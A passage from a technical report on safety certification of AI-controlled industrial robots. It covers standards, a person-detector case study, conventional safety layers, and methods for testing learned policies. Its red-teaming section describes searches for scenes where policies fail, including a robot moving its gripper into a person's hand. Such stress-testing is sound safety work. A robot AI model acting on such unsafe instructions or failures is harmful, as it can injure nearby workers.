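Finally, the maker adds up the failure rates of the function's parts. If the scanner contributes 0.1 dangerous failures per million hours, the logic 0.02 and the braking circuit 0.3, the total is 0.42, which is within the range for PL d. An examiner can check each figure against data sheets and circuit diagrams, and can unplug a cable to see whether the robot stops.

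ISO 13849-1 treats software differently from hardware because software does not wear out and has no comparable failure rate. The maker must instead write a specification, write code to match, and then review and test the code against the specification.

### Failures with nothing broken

Much of this still works if cameras and a network replace the scanner. Cameras and computers also have failure rates, and a camera failure can trigger a stop. The Regulation requires moving parts to stop, or be unable to start, if a component of a protective device is missing or fails.

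When the network mistakes a kneeling cleaner for a pallet, however, no component has failed, so the diagnostics detect no fault. A second computer running the same network makes the same mistake at the same moment. How often this happens depends on how often people kneel in the aisles, not on the age of the parts. The maker could therefore correctly calculate PL d for a detector's hardware even if the detector overlooks one kneeling person in three.

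The trials with the test dummy show roughly how large the gap is. At the busier of the two customers, a failure rate of 0.4% meant 80 failures to stop a year. If that customer's robots run a total of 200,000 hours a year, this is 4 failures in 10,000 hours, which is 400 times the upper limit for PL d and too many even for PL a. But if the network caused all 80, a calculation based on component faults would still give PL d, because it excludes these failures.

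The standard's approach to software does not solve the problem either, because it depends on a specification, and machine learning is most useful where nobody can write one. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, makes this point with the question of what defines a human. It treats the training data as the nearest thing to a specification. An examiner can compare code with a written rule, but with training images can only ask whether the collection is broad enough.

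### Standards for AI in safety functions

The car industry has gone furthest on this. ISO 21448, its standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", addresses hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. It sets out a cycle in which developers define safety requirements, collect data, choose and train a model, measure its performance, and correct the weaknesses they find, repeating these steps until they have enough evidence for a safety argument.

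ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) applies across industries. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that runs alongside one, and classifies AI technology by how far existing functional-safety standards can address it. As a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements that an examiner could check.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to provide such requirements. Kurzidem and colleagues, whose institute is helping to draft it, considered it the most promising of the coming standards, but it was still under development when they wrote and nobody could apply it yet. Their white paper is undated but cites a robot standard from 2025. They found that existing machinery standards hold AI to the same requirements as conventional software and give little guidance on suitable models, useful metrics or ways to reduce errors.

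None of these documents is a harmonised standard under the Machinery Regulation, so following them creates no presumption of conformity. The maker can list them in the technical file as other specifications, but the notified body then has to judge whether a method designed for cars is good enough for a warehouse robot.

### A detector that missed one person in four

The Fraunhofer white paper shows the kind of evidence a maker might put in its file. Kurzidem and colleagues applied the cycle from ISO/PAS 8800 to a fixed robot arm in an industrial hall, where trained workers and driverless vehicles move around it. The arm should stop for a person but keep working when a vehicle passes, so the system has to tell the two apart.

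They first described the operating conditions: light, dust, temperature, the layout of the hall, and everything that moves in it. Each entry has limits and assumptions. For example, people are assumed to walk at up to 1.6 metres per second and move their arms and legs at up to 2 metres per second. An examiner can test against these limits and can also challenge them, since a worker who runs would exceed the walking limit.

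The data came from three ceiling cameras that recorded colour and depth in a laboratory version of the hall. The cameras viewed the arm from different angles, so a person hidden from one might be visible to another. The team looked for scenes that are difficult for common detection algorithms and collected more of them whenever it found a gap. It labelled the people and vehicles itself.

The team wanted a forceful collision between the arm and a worker to be improbable, so it required the network to have a "sufficiently low" rate of missed people, which it defined as PL b, or fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The network missed 1,897 of the 7,532 labelled people in the 2,520 test frames, or 25%. The test set included many hard cases, such as people completely hidden from view, so 25% is not a forecast for an ordinary working day. Because the researchers chose the mix of cases,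 the result also cannot be used to estimate how much lower the ordinary rate would be.

To get from a 25% miss rate to PL b, Kurzidem and colleagues considered combining several frames. If the network has an independent 25.18% chance of missing a person in each frame, the chance that it misses the same person in nine consecutive frames is 0.2518 to the ninth power, or about 4 in a million. This is below the required 1 in 100,000, so they concluded that nine frames would be enough, provided that the frames are statistically independent and the network has no systematic weaknesses.

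An examiner should not accept this calculation as it stands. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a worker who bends to tie a shoe holds the posture for several seconds. If the network misses that worker in one frame, it will probably miss them in nine. The white paper identifies people tying their shoes or carrying boxes as systematic weaknesses of the detector, so its own condition does not hold. The formula also makes higher performance levels suspiciously easy to reach. With eleven frames, the same detector would meet the limit for PL d, and with twelve, the limit for PL e.

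The calculation also compares a chance per person with a limit per hour. If the frames really were independent and one worker entered the area each hour, 4 misses in a million entries would mean 4 in a million hours, which meets PL b. With ten entries an hour, the rate would be four times the permitted limit. Waiting for more frames also takes time. At ten frames a second, nine frames take 0.9 seconds, during which a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second gets 1.4 metres closer to the arm.

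The white paper's other measures are more convincing because they do not depend on the network being right. The additional cameras help when something blocks one view. The team also added a conventional motion detector, which reacts to anything that moves, whether or not it looks like a person. It could detect a worker in an odd posture or a fire-protection suit, but presumably not one lying unconscious on the floor. It would also be hard to use on the warehouse robot, because the robot's cameras move with it and make the whole picture move.

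Kurzidem and colleagues warn against mean average precision, a common summary score for object detection, because a detector can score well and still make dangerous errors. They prefer to count missed people directly. They also recommend testing properties that a count does not capture, such as robustness. For example, they propose that adding a very small amount of noise to clear images should produce no more than 0.01% new errors. An examiner can learn something from such tests about how suddenly the detector might fail, though camera noise is a much smaller change than a new uniform.

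The cycle ends with an assessment of how much confidence the whole argument deserves and what uncertainty remains. After installation, the developers are supposed to keep monitoring the system and use what they learn in the next round. The white paper does not cover the details of this monitoring, so a maker that used it as a model for its technical file would have to work them out itself. The cycle also allows developers to renegotiate a safety requirement that they cannot meet. A maker could do so by narrowing the operating conditions, for instance by keeping people out of the area while the arm moves fast, but it could not renegotiate the legal requirement.

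### The harmonised standards in late 2026

Harmonised standards would save makers and examiners much of this argument. The Official Journal lists more than 800 under the old Machinery Directive. The European Commission intends to cite most of them again under the new Regulation without waiting for full revisions, so committees have been checking each one against the new or changed requirements. By April 2026 the review was nearly complete and covered around 670 standards, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The Commission planned to add restrictions where necessary, and named AI safety as an example. A maker that follows a restricted standard gets no presumption of conformity for the requirements covered by the restriction.

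On 21 October 2026, IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reported that the Commission had not yet published the first list under the Regulation but expected to do so before the end of the year. By then the Commission had shown the expert group examples of possible restrictions, using the standard for two-roll mills, which process rubber and plastics, as one example. The possible restrictions included one on section 1.2.1, which covers control systems. That section also contains new rules on hostile attacks and software logs, so a restriction on it may have nothing to do with AI.

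For robots, the main standard is ISO 10218, which has one part on industrial robots and another on robot applications and cells. In September 2026, the European Commission cited the 2025 editions of both parts without restriction in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026). That citation falls under the old Directive, which has no specific requirements for self-evolving behaviour, and the same decision repeals the whole list of cited standards from 20 January 2027. The citation therefore doesn't show how far ISO 10218 will count for learned safety functions. The new list may well include the standard with a restriction on section 1.2.1.

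In January 2025 the Commission asked the European standards organisations to give priority to developing standards for machines with self-evolving behaviour and for autonomous mobile machinery. The priority standards were due for adoption by 20 January 2026, but IBF Solutions reports that not all were adopted in time. A standard on protecting software and data against corruption is further along. Its public inquiry ended in February 2026, and publication is planned for October.

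Even the standard for risk assessment, ISO 12100, is in dispute. France told the expert group in April that the draft revision appeared incompatible with the Regulation, because it would accept alternatives to fixed or interlocked guards where such guards are impractical. Much of the case for robots in shared aisles depends on these alternatives, so the outcome would matter to the maker of the warehouse robot.

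### The certificate and the report behind it

If the detector passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the type and states that it complies. The certificate also lists the standards and specifications applied, its dates of issue and expiry, and any conditions. These conditions might include a minimum light level or a maximum speed in shared aisles.

Some makers will already have a certificate under the old Directive, such as one for a conventional detection device. These certificates remain valid until they expire, but the product must also meet any new requirements that apply to it. The European Commission told the expert group that a supplementary certificate can cover these requirements and may be limited to AI safety, cybersecurity or both. A buyer or insurer should check whether a certificate covers the whole device or only the part that has changed.

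The certificate does not have to state how often the detector missed people, how many trials it went through or who took part in them. The notified body records its examinations and their outcomes in a separate evaluation report, which it may release only with the maker's agreement, except to meet its duties to the authorities that supervise it. An underwriter who wants the figures has to ask the maker for them, and can make cover conditional on getting them.

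## Can a conventional safety layer make the learned policy acceptable?

Most makers put a separate layer of conventional software and hardware between the learned policy and the motors, so they do not ask an assessor to accept the policy as safe in itself. The layer checks the movements the policy proposes, limits speed, force and position, and stops the robot if a person comes too close. Digit, a two-legged robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, has such a layer. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes a dedicated safety computer on the robot that takes over if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision.

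This makes the examiner's work much easier, because they can test the layer with the worst commands anyone can think of, without running the policy. How much the layer achieves depends on what it can limit. The two main methods are keeping the robot away from people and softening any contact.

### Keeping a distance

In speed-and-separation monitoring, the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before they can touch. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement with two fields around the robot, an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot can run at full speed while everyone is outside the warning field. As a person moves from the edge of the warning field to the edge of the protective field, the robot's permitted speed falls linearly to zero.

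The formula for the size of the protective field comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has since absorbed much of that specification. It also lists applications on mobile platforms among the exclusions from Part 1 of ISO 10218, so the maker of the warehouse robot would need the standard for driverless trucks as well. The reasoning behind the formula is the same for both standards.

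The protective distance is the sum of six terms. For the warehouse robot, assume a person walks straight towards it at 1.6 metres per second while it drives towards them at 1.5. Detection, computing and signalling take 0.3 seconds. The robot then takes one second to stop, braking at 1.5 metres per second squared because harder braking might throw the box off.

| Term | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
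| Distance the person walks until the robot stands still | 1.6 × (0.3 + 1.0) | 2.08 |
| Distance the robot drives before it starts to brake | 1.5 × 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Braking distance | 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) | 0.75 |
| How far a hand or foot can intrude before the sensors register it | assumed | 0.20 |
| Error in the person's measured position | assumed | 0.10 |
| Error in the robot's own position | assumed | 0.05 |
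| **Protective distance** | | **3.63** |

The person walks more than half of the distance. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.8 metres more in the same time and would reach the robot before it had stopped. At a blind corner where the robot first sees people 2 metres away, the same formula limits its speed to only about 0.7 metres per second. If a person is within about 0.8 metres, the robot must already be stationary.

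Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 31 centimetres to the warehouse robot's protective distance, because the robot and the person both keep moving. At ten frames a second, the nine-frame check that Kurzidem and colleagues proposed would bring that distance to 6.1 metres. The calculation also has to use the slowest response. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the functional-safety standards require worst-case execution times, so a network that usually responds in 50 milliseconds but sometimes takes 300 must be treated as always taking 300.

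Examiners should also check the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) used 0.8 metres per second for a small robot arm, on the grounds that the workspace was small. Assuming constant deceleration, its figures give a protective distance of about 35 centimetres, which would rise to 53 at normal walking speed.

### Limiting the force of a collision

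Power-and-force limiting permits contact if it is gentle enough. Each region of the body has a maximum permitted force and a stiffness, which together determine how much energy a collision may transfer. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) shows how to convert this energy limit into a speed limit. The highest permitted speed is *F* ÷ √(*k* × *m*), where *F* is the permitted force, *k* is the stiffness of the body region, and *m* is the combined effective mass of the robot and the body region (the product of the two masses divided by their sum).

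Suppose one of the warehouse robot's arms swings a box into a worker's chest. The permitted force is 280 newtons, and the chest has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kg. If the arm and box have an effective mass of 25 kg, the reduced mass of the two bodies is 15.4 kg, and the arm may move at no more than 0.45 metres per second. If the whole 200 kg robot drives into the worker, the limit falls to 0.31 metres per second. A collision at the robot's top speed of 1.5 metres per second would involve about 24 times the permitted energy.

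The robot therefore needs separation monitoring when it drives at speed and can use force limiting for slow work close to people. The calculation assumes that the worker can be pushed back, which isn't true of a worker pinned against a shelf. A box carried at head height could also hit a face, which tolerates much less force than a chest.

### What TÜV SÜD certified for Agile Robots

Safety layers are certified for specific functions. In July 2024, for example, the testing company TÜV SÜD (2024) certified Safety Core for Robot Applications, embedded software made by Agile Robots of Munich. The one-page certificate lists eleven functions. Six limit the tool's orientation, the speed and torque of each drive, the arm's speed through space, the robot's power, and the force it exerts. The other five handle the emergency stop, the enabling device (a switch the operator holds while the robot may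 move), the operating-mode switch, and configurable safety inputs and outputs.

If an integrator sets the speed limit to 0.25 metres per second, the certificate supports a claim that the arm will stay within that limit. The integrator is responsible for choosing it. Nothing on the list concerns which object the arm picks up, where it puts it down, or whether it should have moved at all. The same certificate would apply whether an engineer programmed the movements or a learned policy produced them.

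The list has no function for detecting people. An integrator could connect a laser scanner for this through the configurable inputs, but would have to calculate the protective distance and show that the scanner is good enough. The list also has no position limits, but a companion certificate from TÜV SÜD (2024) for the control system of the company's Yu 5 robot includes them and specifies performance level PL d.

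Both certificates record a voluntary test, so neither is a type-examination under machinery law. They cite the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, although one is valid until June 2028 and the other until January 2029. Each gives the number of the test report it is based on.

### Two robots sold for work without fences

Mantis Robotics makes the MR-1, an arm that reaches 900 mm, lifts up to 5 kg and moves at up to 10 metres per second. Werner reports in *Safety Certification for Fenceless, High-Speed Industrial Robot* that SGS Fimko, the Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS, certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. Mantis says the arm has 47 safety functions, all at PL d, compared with 17 on commonly used robots. More functions do not by themselves make a robot safer, since a maker can count the speed limit for each joint as one function or as six.

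The certificate is substantial evidence that the arm's safety functions work reliably, but much weaker evidence for the company's claim that the arm runs at industrial speeds next to people. At 10 metres per second, the arm crosses its full reach in less than a tenth of a second, so a buyer would need its sensor range and stopping times to know how close a worker can be before it has to slow down. ISO 10218-1 also treats an arm as partly completed machinery, which leaves the tool, the load and the site to the integrator. According to The Robot Report, Mantis has since presented a new two-armed robot, also intended for mobile bases, as proof that fenceless work is possible "regardless of form factor". The MR-1's certificate does not cover that robot.

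Less evidence supports Digit 5, Agility's newest humanoid. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the company unveiled it in September 2026 for work near people without barriers. Digit 5 uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and stops or sits down if necessary. Neither this article nor Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026) names a certificate. Koetsier reports that Digit 5 will ship in 2027, and that FORT Robotics is supplying a hand-held stop device and systems that extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors.

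An earlier Digit received an "OSHA-recognized safety approval" in November 2025, according to a headline listed in Deploid's *Agility Robotics*, but the headline does not name the certifier or the functions approved. Agility's robots have also operated for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. The earlier Digits worked behind physical barriers, though, so those hours are very weak evidence about whether Digit 5 is safe near people, which for now is a company claim.

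### A robot that falls when it stops

The stop itself is also a problem for Digit, because a walking robot falls over when it loses power, and Digit 5 may be carrying up to 50 pounds (23 kg) at the time. Conventional machines are safe without power. The warehouse robot's brakes, for example, can clamp its wheels and keep it still.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The Siemens team built a work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes between two stations. A light curtain on the open side and an emergency-stop button sent signals to a safety controller, which sent a stop command to the robot by radio. Established methods can give a failure rate for everything up to that command. For a comparable Siemens design, the detection and decision stages have a combined rate of about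 six dangerous failures per billion hours.

That design then cuts the power with two switches, which the humanoid, a G1, could not safely do. Instead, the G1 had to receive the command on an ordinary onboard computer, pass it to its balancing policy, and come to a balanced standstill. No failure rate exists for these steps, so no performance level exists either. A two-legged robot's safety layer therefore depends on the policy at the last step, because the stop works only if the policy that keeps the robot upright still works.

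Agility encountered a version of this problem when it controlled Digit's stop from an external safety controller, because the robot fell if communication failed. It then moved the safety computer onto the robot and added a "category 1" stop, in which the robot comes to a controlled stop before the power goes off. Digit 5 can also sit down, which reduces the height of a possible fall. These improvements are sensible, but they still need the balance control to work for another second or two.

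ISO 25785-1, a standard in preparation, will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or on wheels. In mid-2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, states that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to completion in mid-2028. *Robots humanoïdes* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) reports that there was no publication date as of September 2026. Until the standard is published, assessors of walking robots have no dedicated standard for the stop.

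### Knives and hot liquid

The force calculation for the warehouse robot was based on the arm carrying a box. If the arm moves a knife at the same 0.45 metres per second, the permitted 280 newtons act through the blade's edge, and the worker is badly cut. If the arm carries an open pot of boiling water, the water can scald someone at any speed, even if the robot never touches them.

Much of this falls outside the standards. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), the new edition of ISO 10218-1, excludes hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids, and the draft for balancing robots has the same exclusion. A maker can respond by limiting the operating conditions to closed boxes, which is realistic in a warehouse but not in a kitchen. Conventional limits can also help. For example, the orientation limit in Agile Robots' software could keep a pot upright or a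 blade pointing downwards.

But such a limit would have to apply all the time, or something would have to recognise what the gripper is holding. The chip company NVIDIA argues that traditional safety was built for structured environments and no longer works in unstructured ones, and that "AI-driven safety is the key". NVIDIA sells the hardware for this, but the example of the pot of boiling water supports its argument. Only tests of the policy can show whether it handles such objects sensibly.

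### Time lost to the limits

The 3.63-metre protective distance causes little delay when people only cross the robot's path. If each of the busier customer's 20,000 encounters a year delayed a robot by 30 seconds, the fleet would lose about 170 of its 200,000 hours. The distance is a bigger problem at the packing tables. Someone works at each table all day, so a robot that relied on separation monitoring alone could never reach it.

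The robot could instead approach at the force-limited speed of 0.3 metres per second. The last 3.63 metres would then take 12 seconds instead of about 2.4, so at 30 deliveries an hour the robot would spend nearly five extra minutes of every hour approaching tables. An Agility executive quoted in Claims Journal considers physical barriers even less practical, because nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each one needs plexiglass walls.

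Researchers have found ways to reduce how much a safety layer slows production. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) replaced a fixed stop zone with spheres around each part of the arm, which grow as the arm speeds up and shrink as it slows. Production took 11% longer than with no safety interventions, but less time than with a conventional method that slows the arm according to distance. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds the separation limit into the controller, which predicts how close the person and robot would come during a stop and adjusts the movement in advance. That prediction assumes the person's acceleration stays constant, so a safety margin has to cover the error when it changes. An examiner would have to check that margin, and the added complexity takes away some of the simplicity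 that made a safety layer attractive.

### When the layer itself depends on a trained network

The warehouse robot's safety layer is conventional only from the stop signal onwards, because that signal depends on the trained network that detects people. Other robots have the same weakness. Agility plans to run Digit 5's human detection on an NVIDIA computer. *Fenceless MR-1 Robot Sets New Benchmark for Human-Robot Safety* describes the MR-1 as using AI to perceive its surroundings, but does not specify whether any certified function depends on that AI.

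Agility wants makers to measure how well a safety model performs, including how well the system detects the model's failures, and to monitor deployed robots for conditions nobody anticipated. NVIDIA offers an inspection lab that it says certifiers including TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions and SGS recognise as part of their process. The lab prepares products for certification but does not replace the certifier. Because NVIDIA also supplies the parts under inspection, an assessor should want to see the test data as well as the lab's conclusion.

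Other companies avoid the trained network. Sonair (2026) sells a safety-certified ultrasonic sensor that detects objects in three dimensions, whereas an ordinary laser scanner covers only a single plane. Sensory Robotics (2026) offers a system for existing industrial robots that measures distance with light and slows or stops the robot as someone approaches. A sensor of this kind could detect a kneeling cleaner without having to recognise a person. If the warehouse robot's stop relied on it alone, the robot would also have no learned safety function for a notified body to assess.

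But the sensor would also register shelves and pallets, and a robot that picks goods from shelves has to approach them. The maker could program the layer to ignore known shelves, but then it might miss a cleaner kneeling against one. Alternatively, the maker could let the robot approach any object at the force-limited speed, which is safer but slower. The network can save time by telling a person from a pallet, and the maker has to decide whether that is worth producing the additional evidence.

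### What still has to be shown about the policy

With a sound layer, some claims no longer depend on the policy, and testers need not spend trials on them.

| Claim about the warehouse robot | Where the evidence has to come from |
|---|---|
| It never drives faster than 1.5 metres per second | The layer |
| Its arms stay within the permitted space and force | The layer |
| It stops for a person in the aisle | The layer, including tests of the detection network |
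| It does not drop a box on someone's foot | The policy and the gripper |
| It does not put a box down on someone's hand | The policy, though the layer limits the force |
| It does not carry open containers of hot liquid | The policy, or a rule about which goods enter the aisle |

The policy also affects how often the robot relies on its safety layer. Suppose a new policy sends the robot along a shorter route past the packing tables, which doubles the encounters at the busier customer. The expected number of failures to stop also doubles, from 80 a year to 160, but an assessor who examines only the layer would find no change.

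## How are learned robots tested, and what do the tests find?

Evidence about the policy itself comes from tests, of which developers and researchers use four main kinds.

| Kind of test | What the testers do | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Physical trials | Run the policy on a real robot many times | A success rate, or a ranking of several policies |
| Simulated trials | Run it in a physics simulator, or in a video model that predicts what the cameras would show | The same, at much lower cost |
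| Red-teaming | Search for scenes in which the policy fails | A list of failures, sometimes with predicted success rates |
| Danger recognition | Give a model a hazardous scene or instruction and check its response | The share of correct answers, refusals or broken rules |

Most of these tests measure whether the robot completes its task. Only a few record anything about danger.

### Physical trials

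In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) ran 1,800 trials on real robots to test whether a policy learns a new task better after training on hundreds of others. The team ran each policy 50 times on each real task under each set of conditions, and usually 200 times in simulation. The operators did not know which policy they were running, and before each attempt they matched the objects' positions to a reference picture. Other reviewers later rechecked about a quarter of the recorded attempts and disagreed with 2.3% of the verdicts on success.

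The broad training helped. A policy that had practised only setting a breakfast table never completed the whole task, and the broadly trained policy got further with 15% of the demonstrations. But the success rates would be of little use to an assessor. The team made the tasks hard enough that policies would succeed in about half their attempts, where differences between them are clearest. With easier starting positions, the same policies would have scored higher. The rates are also imprecise, since even after 50 attempts, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

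*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) took almost the opposite approach, letting evaluators at seven universities make up their own scenes and tasks. All of them used the same type of robot arm. They ran two policies one after the other from matching starting positions, without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. The study covered seven policies and 612 comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The comparisons ranked the policies more accurately than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks.

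A ranking does not show how often or how badly even the best policy fails. An underwriter would be more interested in RoboArena's entry check. Before a newly submitted policy joins the pool, a specially trained evaluator runs it in a few scenes and steps in if the policy is about to damage the robot. The number of these interventions would be useful evidence, but the ranking includes only policies that passed the check.

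*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) did count such interventions. Arkhangelskiy's company, Positronic Robotics, tested four publicly available policies on one arm that moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between two bins. An operator who did not know which policy was running could press a safety stop. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a safety stop, with 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

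| Policy | Runs | Runs ended by a safety stop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 165 | 7 (4.2%) | 2–8% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 165 | 7 (4.2%) | 2–8% |
| ACT | 151 | 3 (2.0%) | 1–6% |
| SmolVLA | 118 | 22 (18.6%) | 13–27% |

SmolVLA clearly needed more stops than the other three policies, but the data show no clear difference among those three. All stops are labelled the same, so an arm about to scrape the bin counts the same as one about to hit the operator. The rate also depends on how cautious the operator was. Still, this is one of the few published figures that help estimate how often a learned robot does something a bystander would want to stop. The operator stopped between one run in 50 and one in five, depending on the policy, and the warehouse would have no one standing by to do this.

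Most published tests are much smaller. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that 10 to 20 attempts per condition was usual and that none gave confidence intervals. With 10 attempts, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, according to *RoboLab* (2026). *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that even 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 83%. *HABIT* (2026) defends using 20 attempts without error bars on the grounds that this is standard practice and more runs would take too many resources. The practice is indeed standard, but *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes the Toyota team, which sees a significant risk that many robotics papers "are measuring statistical noise".

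### How well do simulated results predict real ones?

Simulation avoids the shortage of trials. A physics simulator calculates how objects move from the shapes, masses and friction that someone has entered. A learned video model, often called a world model, instead predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's commanded movement. The policy reacts to the predicted images as if they were real. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes repeating the RoboArena procedure for eight policies in such a model, which took the equivalent of only 100 hours on one data-centre chip.

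*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between RoboWorld's scores and the real leaderboard. Two sets of scores can have a perfect correlation of 1 and still differ, because correlation measures only how closely they rise and fall together in a straight line. If a simulator gave three policies success rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the real rates were 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation would be 1.

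Something close to this happened in *SimFoundry* (2026), which tests policies in simulated copies of real scenes. On a dish-stacking task, the policies had these success rates:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

The correlation was 0.883. A developer using the simulation to choose among these policies would correctly avoid GR00T, but the simulation also shows a large difference between two policies that did equally well in reality. An underwriter who treated the simulated rates as real-world rates would badly misjudge all three.

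Simulation can understate or overstate how often a robot succeeds in reality. *DREAM* (2026) found simulated success mostly 7 to 14 points below real success. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 points. Among paired attempts from matching starting positions, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real robot. Much of the gap came from one object, a plastic bin that was far lighter in reality and slid away when the robot touched it. *SO-101 Bench* recommends treating simulated rates as an upper limit on real ones, which would have been wrong for *DREAM*. On one of the Toyota team's tasks, turning a mug the right way up, the simulator's time limit seems to have lowered the success rate by cutting off attempts that would have succeeded.

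The largest comparison with real trials is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The study adapted the video generator Veo to predict the four camera views of a two-armed table-top robot, then checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real attempts, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The video model ranked the versions accurately under normal conditions. For the best version, it also predicted which changes would reduce success most. Unfamiliar objects to pick up had the largest effect, followed by a new background, and soft toys lying nearby had the smallest. The correlation between predicted and real results was 0.86, but it covers only four kinds of change. Predicted success rates were too low throughout. Each simulated attempt lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared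 from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else.

Some high correlations come from an easier test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies over 540 evaluations, but its video model was given the movements the policies had made in matching real sessions. The model reconstructed known attempts, so the result is weaker evidence about attempts not yet made on a real robot.

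A video model can also estimate average success rates well while missing rare events. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) compared two video models with 105 real attempts, of which nine succeeded, judging by the percentages it reports. One of the models, Cosmos-Predict2.5, reproduced none of the nine successes. Its estimates of the policies' success rates were still off by only 7.6 percentage points on average, because nearly every attempt failed both in reality and in the video. For a robot that usually works, the rare events are the dangerous failures, and a video model could miss all of them and still give a nearly correct success rate.

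*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video models and found that they also struggle to show how and when a policy fails. The main comparisons used a conventional simulator as the reference, so the size of the errors could differ in the real world. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 pairs of similar scenes, 95% of the predictions understated the change. An assessor who relied on these models would think the robot could operate in a wider range of conditions than it should.

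Video models sometimes show a finished task after the gripper has failed to grasp the object. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes training a model against this fault, which reduced the average error in its success rates, measured against a simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 points. The models will probably continue to improve, but each one needs checking against real trials of the robot being assessed. Otherwise simulated runs may add nothing, however many there are. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a study in which adding simulated runs to real ones did not make the estimate more precise when the correlation between them was low.

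### Searching for failures

A red team looks for the scenes in which a policy does worst. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to find these scenes without first running the robot in them. An image generator edits photographs of the robot's normal scene, for example by changing the lighting or adding a rubbish bin. The policy processes each edited picture, and software measures how much the policy's internal response differs from its responses to normal pictures. A picture counts as familiar if the difference is within a threshold, and the share of familiar pictures is the predicted success rate. The researchers set the threshold so that the prediction roughly matches the robot's actual success rate in the normal scene.

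Researchers checked the method with more than 500 physical attempts, using two policies and 12 changes to the scene. Both policies succeeded about 65% of the time under normal conditions. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Part of that error is due to chance, because each real success rate came from only about 20 attempts.

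Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres was the most damaging change, cutting one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%. A person standing near the table made little difference to the success rate. But success meant grasping the object, so the result doesn't show how close the arm came to the person.

The developers can use such findings to improve the policy. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 more demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions, and after retraining, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions. The method cannot find problems that don't show in a picture, such as a box that is much heavier than it looks. The warehouse robot will probably handle some boxes like that.

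Choromanski and colleagues used their Veo model to look for dangerous behaviour rather than failed tasks. They generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, and kept those in which the policy would need both the image and the instruction to act safely. The simulated robot moved its gripper into a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. When told to close a laptop, it shut it with scissors still lying on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same. A force limit might protect the person's hand, but it probably wouldn't protect the laptop's screen.

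These findings are valuable because nobody had to risk a real hand to discover them. But they are only examples, and the paper does not state how many scenes the robot handled safely.

Newer methods automate more of the search. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) describes one that varies simulated scenes and keeps as diverse a set of them as possible, to avoid finding the same weakness repeatedly. The paper tests three policies and also uses the successful attacks to retrain them. The search relies on task success for feedback, so a recorded failure may be as minor as not grasping a cup.

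All of these searches concern ordinary use; hostile instructions can also make robots act dangerously.

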